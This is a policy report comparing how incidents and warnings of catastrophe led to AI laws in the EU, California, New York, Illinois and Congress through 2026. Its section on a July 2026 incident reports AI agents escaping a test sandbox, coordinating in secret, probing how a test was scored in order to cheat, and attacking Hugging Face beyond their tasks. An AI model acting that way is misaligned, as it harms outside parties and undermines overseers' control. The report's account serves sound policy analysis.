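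Some laws would have failed even if legislators had spent more time on them. A court can strike down a law that punishes only one viewpoint, even if the law covers only speech the state could otherwise prohibit. Mendez cited the law professor Eugene Volokh, who goes further and argues that lies about election campaigns and government officials should be immune from punishment, though narrow rules on lies about voting procedures might be acceptable. On that view, a state could write a better law against lies about how people vote, but no wording would let it ban false depictions of politicians in general. And if Section 230 blocks states from requiring platforms to remove content, only Congress can change that.

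## Did warnings of catastrophe really produce laws more slowly?

By the usual count, warnings of catastrophe did produce laws more slowly, but in California most of the 11-month difference comes from the choice of starting dates. The state enacted SB 53, its frontier-risk law, 28 months after the extinction statement of May 2023, and SB 1119, its stricter chatbot law, 17 months after Adam Raine's death. The legislature spent about the same time on each bill. The European Union agreed on rules for the most advanced models about six months after the statement. There is better evidence that incidents produce more laws than that they produce laws faster.

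### The EU's rules for the largest models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without any duties specific to general-purpose models, which can be used for many different tasks. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made that gap obvious. Two committees of the European Parliament voted for duties on such models on May 11, 2023, nineteen days before the extinction statement, so the statement did not start the process. It may have helped later, since Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted it in her annual address to Parliament that September, while negotiators were still arguing about how strict the rules should be.

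In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. The December 9 deal kept the duties binding but placed the heaviest ones only on models with "systemic risk". It also let companies use a code of practice to show that they comply. The member states gave their final approval in May 2024.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The developer must test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. Systemic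 risk also includes serious effects on public health and fundamental rights, so politicians could support these rules without worrying about extinction.

### California's veto and second attempt

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, eight months after the extinction statement. The link between the two is unusually direct, because the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, co-sponsored the bill through its political arm. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the statement, also backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Wiener wanted legislators to act on warnings and complained of "a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen".

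The bill would have required developers of very large models to adopt a safety plan before training and include a way to shut the model down. It would also have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, replacing a planned regulator with a nine-member board and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. The San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organisations still registered opposition.

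Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He added that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. This supports the claim that concrete harms lead to laws more readily than warnings of catastrophe, since the same governor, choosing among bills from the same legislature in the same month, preferred the narrower ones. That month he also signed the two election-deepfake laws that a federal judge later ruled against, so better drafting does not explain his choice.

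After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for a report on frontier models. The report, published in June 2025, described growing evidence that AI could enable hacking and biological attacks or escape human control, and it recommended more transparency. Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations. The Senate had passed an early version 37 to 0 in May, before the Assembly added most of the duties on developers. The Senate passed the final version 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

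Under SB 53, large developers must publish and follow a safety plan, and report on each new model before releasing it. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking these duties, but not for causing a disaster in itself.

In the last weeks, according to the San Francisco Public Press, negotiators cut the maximum fine from $10 million, dropped outside audits and left contractors without whistleblower protection. Developers must report the theft of a model only if someone dies or is injured, although a thief could remove its safeguards long before that. One change made the law stricter. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Wiener why a catastrophe had to involve 100 victims, and the final text sets the threshold at 50.

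Three advocacy groups, Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53. They told legislators that the bill required very little of large companies compared with what those companies already did voluntarily. Common Sense Media, which also campaigned for chatbot laws, supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that companies would have to prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". Legislators passed the bill without an incident that would have answered this objection.

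### New York and Illinois

New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December 19. She had proposed replacing the whole text with California's, almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

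The compromise, which Hochul signed in March 2026, dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Legislators had already removed outside audits and whistleblower protections. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and won a new state office funded by developers. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains California's rule that developers must report a stolen model only after a death or injury. The earlier New York bill had also covered thefts that only increased the danger.

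The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, named no victim when they announced the law. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) instead cites expert warnings about AI-enabled attacks and loss of control. Hochul also had a political reason to sign. President Trump had issued his order against state AI laws a week earlier, and she wrote on X that the federal government did not care about protecting people from AI.

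Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It has the same definitions as the other two state laws and the same fines as New York's, but adds annual outside audits, starting in 2028, of whether a company follows its own safety plan. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project pointed out that a company could pass such an audit and still release something risky (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

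TechNet, another trade group, complained that auditors would have no national standards to apply. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, the House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* credits a "sudden change of heart" by an important voice in the debate, apparently OpenAI, with helping the bill.

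The sponsors of SB 315 cited both the risk of catastrophe and reported harm, so the bill is not a clean test of what warnings can do. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said the dangers were no longer theoretical, and cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a town's water utility.

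### The elapsed times

Intervals in the table are rounded to the nearest month. For South Korea and the EU, enactment means the legislature's final approval. For the frontier-risk laws, the interval starts with the extinction statement of May 30, 2023.

| Law | Starting event | First bill | Enacted | Months from event | Months from first bill | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
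| **Harm-specific** | | | | | | | |
| South Korea's deepfake amendments | Telegram scandal, August 2024 | Unclear | September 2024 | 1 | Unclear | Not to buy, save or watch sexual deepfakes | 3 years in prison; 7 for making them |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | School cases, October 2023 | June 2024 | May 2025 | 19 | 11 | Not to publish intimate images without consent; platforms remove them in 48 hours | 3 years in prison; $53,088 per violation for platforms |
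| California SB 243 | Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | January 2025 | October 2025 | 20 | 8 | Suicide protocol; reminders for minors | $1,000 per violation, or actual losses if greater |
| EU nudification ban | Grok scandal, turn of 2026 | November 2025, without the ban | June 2026 | 6 | 7 | Not to offer nudification systems | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| California SB 1119 | Adam Raine's death, April 2025 | February 2026 | September 2026 | 17 | 7 | Risk assessments, time limits and audits | $15,000 per child for an intentional violation, plus damages |
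| **Frontier-risk** | | | | | | | |
| EU model rules | Extinction statement | April 2021, without the model rules | May 2024 | 12 | 37 | Test models and reduce systemic risk | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 | Extinction statement | January 2025 | September 2025 | 28 | 9 | Publish and follow safety plans; report incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Extinction statement | March 2025 | December 2025 | 31 | 9 | As in California, with faster reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
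| Illinois SB 315 | Extinction statement | January 2025, as a loan bill | July 2026 | 37 | 17 | As in New York, plus annual audits | $1 million, then $3 million |

The median time from event to law is 17 months for the harm-specific laws and about 30 for the frontier-risk laws, but the method is biased against warnings. It counts every frontier-risk law from one statement in 2023, so each state that copies California adds a longer interval, whereas it counts each harm-specific law from a new incident. SB 1119 would have taken 34 months if the count had started from an earlier death, such as Juliana Peralta's in November 2023.

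Counting from the first bill can also overstate how long a law took. SB 315 appears to have taken 17 months because its sponsors put their text into an old bill about predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The Senate passed the AI version on May 21, 2026, less than seven weeks before Pritzker signed it. The EU's 37 months include two years in which the AI Act had no rules for these models.

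California's SB 53 and SB 1119 are easier to compare, because Newsom signed each one within a year or so of vetoing a stricter bill on the same subject. The stricter chatbot bill was AB 1064, which Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025 and Newsom vetoed that October.

| Counting from | Months to SB 53 | Months to SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier warning or death | 30 (open letter calling for a pause in AI development, March 2023) | 34 (Peralta's death) |
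| The event people usually cite | 28 (extinction statement) | 17 (Raine's death) |
| The first, stricter bill | 20 (SB 1047) | 19 (AB 1064) |
| The veto of that bill | 12 | 11 |
| The bill that became law | 9 | 7 |

The large gap appears in only one of the five rows, and in the first row the chatbot law is slower. SB 53 took about 11 years if the count starts with Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the risk of AI catastrophe to a wide audience, but legislators would have had nothing to regulate in 2014 because no frontier model existed.

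The similar figures in the last row are weak evidence about politics, because California's legislature works to an annual timetable. Members introduce most bills by February and the governor acts on them by the autumn, so almost any bill that succeeds in its first year takes seven to nine months. An incident can get a bill introduced or help it pass that year, but it can't make it pass much faster.

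The gap also narrows, from 11 months to four, when measured to the date the laws start to bind companies rather than the date they were signed. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, 31 months after the extinction statement. Most of SB 1119's duties start on July 1, 2027, 27 months after Raine's death.

In the EU, the speed advantage of incidents over warnings shrank less. Negotiators agreed on the nudification ban about four months after the Grok scandal began, and it received final approval after six months. They agreed on the model rules, which were part of a much larger law, about six months after the extinction statement, and final approval came after twelve.

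### Bills that stalled and incidents without laws

The table includes only bills that became law, so it overstates how quickly incidents lead to legislation. Many bills that followed incidents have failed or are still pending. Senators first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, months after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's research on harm to teenagers. By early December 2026 it had been pending, through several versions, for about 58 months, longer than any law in the table took. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, had been pending for 34 months, and the GUARD Act on AI companions for 13. Congress has passed no broad law on children's online safety since 1998.

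Warnings of catastrophe have produced no federal law comparable to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which grew out of concrete incidents. In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senators behind the GUARD Act, also introduced a bill to make developers submit their most advanced models for federal testing. Like the GUARD Act, it does not appear to have become law.

Some serious incidents led to no law, or only to scattered local ones. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid out about $25 million after a video call in which deepfakes imitated senior colleagues. The case was famous, but it does not seem to have produced a new law. Fraud was already a crime, so legislators had no obvious gap to fill, and a company that loses money attracts less sympathy than a teenager who has been harmed.

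Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in January 2020 because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. He testified to Congress the next year, but a bill that members had already introduced to restrict the technology never passed. Several cities and states have limited police use of facial recognition, some of them before his arrest, and Detroit changed its own rules when it settled his lawsuit in 2024. Police forces value the technology and so have a reason to oppose limits, while nobody has a comparable interest in defending sexual deepfakes.

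A death can even make a law less likely. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The Senate was considering a bill to let manufacturers put more of these cars on the road. Critics used the crash to argue that the bill was too weak, and it lapsed at the end of the year. Congress did not pass a stricter one.

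Warnings also often fail to produce laws. The March 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no government imposed one. Nobody has tracked a full list of AI incidents and warnings to see which led to laws, so it isn't known whether incidents or warnings do so more often.

### Template, cost, opposition and scope

Newsom's decisions in 2024 and 2025 come close to a natural experiment. He received a strict and a milder bill on frontier risk (SB 1047 and SB 53) and a strict and a milder bill on chatbots (AB 1064 and SB 243). He vetoed both strict bills and signed both milder ones, and he vetoed AB 1064 only weeks after the news of Raine's death. In these four cases, the bills' demands on companies, rather than the presence of a victim, predicted his decisions. However, SB 53 came later than SB 1047, and Newsom may have found it easier to veto AB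 1064 because he could sign SB 243 on the same day.

SB 1119 complicates this because it is strict and Newsom still signed it. However, OpenAI supported it, and in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, Lecher (2026) contrasted its broad support with the fight over a social media law Newsom signed the same day. OpenAI also supported the strictest of the state frontier-risk laws, in Illinois. Opposition also fell between California's two frontier-risk bills. SB 1047 had 165 opponents, while the Senate's final analysis of SB 53 listed eight, though the two counts may not include the same kinds of opponent.

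Having an existing law to copy or extend seems to affect how quickly legislators act at least as much as whether they are responding to a harm story or a catastrophe warning. California needed two attempts and 20 months to write the first American frontier-risk law. New York then used California's text to settle a dispute between its governor and legislature, and Illinois copied most of the result. South Korea's legislators could respond to the country's Telegram scandal in one month because they were extending existing offences.

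Cost and scope are hard to separate, and both the TAKE IT DOWN Act and SB 53 required little of AI developers. Every American frontier-risk law that passed had lost its ban on releasing dangerous models or never had one. That may be the clearest sign that warnings, which got legislators to demand information from companies, could not get them to stop a company from releasing a model.

SB 1119 shows legislators going further for an identifiable group of victims. It regulates how a product behaves and lets families sue for damages, whereas none of the three state frontier-risk laws lets an injured person sue. Identifiable victims explain only part of this difference, because a two-hour daily limit is also much easier to specify than a safe level of risk from a model that does not yet exist.

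### The claim that survives

The claim that incidents produce laws faster than warnings do holds for the dates people usually choose and for a few cases in which legislatures quickly extended existing crimes. It does not hold for the time a legislature spends on a bill, or for much of what Congress has considered. The claim is harder to test for warnings of extinction, because the frontier-risk laws that passed define catastrophe as something far less severe. The sponsors of those laws relied mostly on expert reports and on companies' own statements about the dangers.

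Incidents have a much clearer advantage in the number and reach of the laws they produced. More than 40 states have laws on sexual deepfakes, 31 had laws on election deepfakes by June 2026, and at least eleven had chatbot laws. Three states, all led by Democrats, had comprehensive frontier-risk laws, whereas chatbot laws have also passed in Republican-led states. But MultiState finds only a handful of frontier-risk bills among the thousands of AI bills in each session, so three laws may be a respectable success rate. Illinois legislators also estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. A developer can hardly build a separate model for each of them, so advocates of frontier-risk laws need far fewer states than campaigners against deepfakes do.

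## What happened after a frontier AI system caused a real incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The victim was a company, and nobody was physically hurt. Congress does not appear to have passed a law in response by early December. State officials acted sooner, mostly by using existing laws.

### The attack

An AI agent is a model that can act on a computer over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI explained in its technical report on the incident that it was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and ran the agents in an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents got out on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and 13.

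Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21. OpenAI said the attack had not affected its customers' data, and that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never intended to release.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In May, agents in training had begun leaving each other messages, and some had reached the internet without permission. On June 26, agents took over an internal service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI discovered the takeover only on July 5, after the service had failed. It shut the service down, made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, a day before agents escaped again. The company conceded that, in hindsight, some of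 these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI also let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigate at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together to cheat. OpenAI had first said the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

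METR had so much material to analyse that it relied heavily on AI agents, which it said were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information, though METR said it would disclose any important removals. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It admitted that it had considered whether its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stood by its conclusions.

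The attack meets most of Birkland's criteria for a potential focusing event. It was sudden and rare, it suggested worse to come, and legislators and the public learned of it at the same time. But it affected no obvious community beyond one company and its users. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, publicly called it "quite mind-blowing" that the agents had acted autonomously, a very different kind of statement from a parent's testimony. The most striking facts also came late. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had believed one or two agents were involved until METR published on August 26. That month, most participants in Engagious's focus groups had not heard of the attack.

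### No duty to report it

SB 53, California's frontier-risk law, did not require OpenAI to report the attack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disclosed that models escaped their controls, so nobody outside the other companies knows whether their models have done the same. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED he still considered the law strong but did not think the work was finished.

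Advocates of frontier-risk laws could therefore point to a real event that had exposed a specific gap in an existing statute, which they usually can't do. Legislators could close the gap with a fairly short amendment extending the reporting duty to serious escapes during internal tests, much as many states had extended older laws to sexual deepfakes.

### Congress before the September warnings

The incident came at a bad time for AI legislation in Congress. Semafor had reported in June that the chances of passing any AI bill that year were shrinking. When OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026).

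Congress already had several bills to consider. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a comprehensive one, the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies it as H.R. 9925. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had proposed testing frontier models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had been considering a markup of AI bills on July 29 but dropped it, saying that child safety came first. In early August, the committee advanced its four bills on children's online safety. In this case, child safety competed with broader AI legislation for the committee's time.

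### The September talks

In the second week of September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also publicly voiced fears about their companies' products. On September 10, news broke that Cruz, the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were working on an AI safety bill.

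LaCasse, citing Semafor's sources, wrote that the resignation had largely motivated the bill. In the Semafor article, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) was more cautious, reporting that the warnings had "jolted" some lawmakers awake but that the bill was already in the works, with companies and advocacy groups commenting on a draft. The resignation probably added urgency to talks that had already begun.

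Even so, the most visible burst of activity in Congress came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and within days of a warning about extinction. This timing does not fit well with the claim that incidents, rather than warnings, move legislators. The summer recess does not fully explain the delay, because Congress was in session when OpenAI disclosed the attack, and members had not yet returned to Washington when the September talks became public. The attack and the warnings also reinforced each other. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked Senate leaders for a vote on their bill for federal testing of advanced AI. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argued that incidents involving "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about what such agents could do. They had introduced the bill a year earlier,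 so the attack gave them a new argument for an existing proposal, much as Kingdon's theory predicts.

OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, also lobbied for a law. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote on September 9, "The AI policy window is open, for now."

By September 11, senators were again divided over how far the bill should go, according to Gold (2026), *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had publicly raised concerns. Three days later, Stan relayed a Reuters report that the Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies as well as override state laws.

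On September 16, a coalition including Common Sense Media and the Center for AI Safety's political arm wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups cited both the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers. They wanted binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, but opposed Congress replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. This opposition conflicted with a central feature of the reported draft.

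The same day, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent to a bill requiring a "kill switch" that AI companies would control. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy thought a broader bill was impossible before the November elections and unlikely in the "lame duck" session after them.

Senators had too many remedies to choose from, and most would have done little about the attack that had just happened.

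| Proposal | Main idea | Likely effect on an attack like July's |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | Address catastrophic risks, which Cruz described as biological or nuclear | Little, if limited to those threats |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI | Possibly useful, if it monitored companies' internal tests |
| Kennedy | Kill switch controlled by the company | Little, because OpenAI noticed only after the attack |
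| Warner | Tests before release | Little, because the attack happened during a test |
| Senator Bernie Sanders (planned) | Ban superintelligence and pause AI development | Would prevent new models of this kind, at a very high cost to industry |

By September 29, the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement and said, "I'm frustrated by that." Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold. Cruz also blocked a Democratic bill.

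### The White House and the voluntary accord

The House was even less likely to act. Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 13 that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and the House was about to recess until after the election. The next day, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

The administration preferred voluntary arrangements. Before the attack, Trump had issued an order suggesting that companies give the government 30 days to review new models before release. In August, the White House described a voluntary security framework to a few technology companies but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked to see the framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, LaCasse reported.

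Trump also reached a voluntary accord with AI companies. An accord can take effect without 60 votes in the Senate, and companies that fear bad publicity may well keep their promises. But the accord gives the government no clear way to punish a company that breaks its promises. The September coalition had already raised this objection to voluntary commitments, saying they went only as far as the companies allowed.

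Revisions to the FRONTIER Act and an outline of another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, came out on November 19, after the election. Neither appears to have become law, and any bill that has not passed by early January 2027, when control of Congress is due to change, will lapse. Before the election, House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI, with the power to compel testimony, in case they won the chamber. Democrats on existing committees might resist giving up authority to it. The select committee could keep the July attack on the agenda, but its sponsors would still need a bill that both chambers accept.

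### Did the attack change California's audit laws?

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent audits of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. Both bills were already before the legislature when the attack happened, although the timing makes them look like a response to it. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025, and the Senate passed it 31 to 7 in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). An Assembly committee approved it on July 1, a week before the agents escaped.

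*SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that support for audits was already growing. Committee staff quoted a June essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing and auditing of frontier models. Illinois enacted its own audit requirement on July 6.

SB 813 became weaker over the summer. In the committee's version, a new state commission would have written safety standards for auditors to apply. The final law drops the commission and requires an existing agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess AI risks. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly states that no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit. A developer might still want an audit, because a court can consider it if someone later sues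 over harm.

AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars anyone not on it from conducting audits that state law requires. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them, saying California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed.

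No senator voted against SB 813 on its final passage on August 30. The attack may have won over some of the seven who had opposed the bill in January, or they may have dropped their objections because the bill now required less. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney linked the signing to that week's news that advanced AI systems "pose real threats to humanity". But he also called the framework voluntary and traced it to the governor's expert panel, which had reported a year before the attack. The attack may therefore have made the bill easier to pass, but there is no sign that it made the bill stricter. Neither law closes the gap in SB 53's reporting rules.

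### State attorneys general and the suit against OpenAI

State attorneys general investigated without a new law. On August 4, a coalition of them wrote to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Fifteen states joined in demanding transparency and accountability, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. By then, OpenAI had said it would slow its development of models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). As with Character.AI and Grok, the company announced changes before any new law required them.

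California sued OpenAI on November 16, four months after the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control, while knowingly running dangerous ones in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state wants civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to fix the problem.

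In its complaint, the state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This makes the case easier to argue, because the state only has to show that a company behaved carelessly and misled people, without persuading a judge of any theory about AI escaping human control. But it also draws attention away from the agents' behaviour, which is what worries safety researchers.

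The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. But OpenAI's technical report says the company noticed suspicious activity itself and then informed Hugging Face. No court has decided the case. A win for the state would bind only OpenAI, though other developers would probably take notice.

### What was missing?

Senators, governors' offices and at least fifteen attorneys general took notice of the attack even though it had no named victim. A named victim might have kept it in the news for longer, but victims do not guarantee a law, as the stalled GUARD Act shows.

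Victims can also help by pointing to a narrow remedy, as Elliston Berry's complaint about Snapchat pointed to the 48-hour removal deadline. The equivalent complaint here is that OpenAI took about a week to notice what its agents had done. A rule on monitoring internal tests or reporting escapes would address this, but the main proposals in Congress dealt with other things.

Presidential support, which had helped the TAKE IT DOWN Act pass, was also missing. In September 2026, Trump and Johnson were dismissive, so a Senate agreement would probably have failed in the House. But the majority leader took part in the Senate talks, and when the talks stalled, Cruz blamed the parties' failure to agree, not the president.

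Time was short, but legislatures can act quickly when they agree on a remedy, as South Korea's did on deepfakes. American senators had to choose between several untested proposals and decide what would happen to state laws. The lack of an agreed remedy therefore seems to best explain the stalemate, although a single case cannot separate its effect from that of the president's opposition. It is also too early to judge how quickly Congress responded, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act took 19 months from the school cases that inspired it, and by early December 2026 fewer than five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face.

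## Can child-safety bills carry frontier-risk rules into law?

In 2026, legislators in Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Illinois introduced bills that combined child-safety and frontier-risk duties. None became law in that form. Illinois enacted frontier-risk duties alone, and Nebraska enacted child-safety duties alone. Connecticut added one small frontier provision to a long online-safety law.

### Stepping stone or substitute?

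Some advocates see child-safety laws as a step toward frontier-risk rules. The technology founder who posted on LessWrong expects legislators to expand a law written for one harm to cover others. Child-safety laws might also bring parents' groups and AI safety groups together, and might provide a state with auditors, enforcement staff and an incident-reporting system, all of which a frontier-risk law could later use. Senator Steve Padilla's office made a narrower version of the argument in a press release that called SB 243, California's first chatbot law, "a first step" and announced new language to strengthen it.

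Others fear that child-safety laws will take the place of frontier-risk rules by using up legislators' time and letting them tell voters they have dealt with AI. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance has voiced a version of this worry, as have Trippenbach and colleagues. Neither opposes protecting children, and Hiner's group campaigns for stronger chatbot laws.

Each view could be right in different states, but they imply different outcomes when a bill that combines child-safety and frontier-risk rules struggles to pass. If child safety is a stepping stone to frontier rules, its supporters would probably help keep the frontier duties in the bill, whereas if it is a substitute, legislators would probably drop those duties and pass the rest.

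### What the bundled bills would have done

The four bills seem to share a model. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* traces them to the frontier laws that California and New York enacted in 2025. The Tennessee and Illinois bills had the same title. The Secure AI Project, one of the groups behind California's SB 53, promoted the bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee.

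The findings in Nebraska's version, the *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act* (2026), cited both experts' warnings of "grave and catastrophic risks" and "recent events" that had shown the danger to minors. The bill defined a "covered risk" as either a catastrophic risk or a child safety risk. A catastrophic risk meant much the same as in SB 53. A child safety risk was a foreseeable risk that a chatbot would behave toward a minor in a way that would count, if a human did it, as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. The child safety category would have covered individual suicides, which SB 53's definition leaves out.

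The bills would have given companies much the same duties for both kinds of risk. Companies would have had to write, publish and follow a safety plan, involve outside assessors and report incidents to the state. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project told Nebraska legislators that developers should write their own standards and the state should hold them to their promises. This approach suits frontier models because few legislators know what to require of their developers. But it would have given parents less than most chatbot laws do, because the bills did not themselves require reminders, age checks or limits on simulated romance.

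The bills' frontier-risk rules were in some ways stricter than California's SB 53. Unlike SB 53, the bills in Utah, Nebraska and Illinois required developers to report any stolen model. They also required a report when a developer lost control of a model in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt. A law with that wording might have required OpenAI to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July.

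The child-safety half varied more. In Nebraska and Illinois, it applied to chatbot companies with annual revenue of at least $25 million and a million monthly users. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) applied only to frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million, so it would probably not have covered Character.AI, the company that Sewell Setzer's mother sued.

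Some victims fell outside both categories. Deseret News linked Utah's bill to cases like Jacob Irwin's. After long exchanges with ChatGPT, Irwin spent 60 days recovering from what doctors diagnosed as AI-induced mania. He supported the bill, but he turned 30 during the episode, so the child-safety duties would not have covered him.

### Utah: both bills failed

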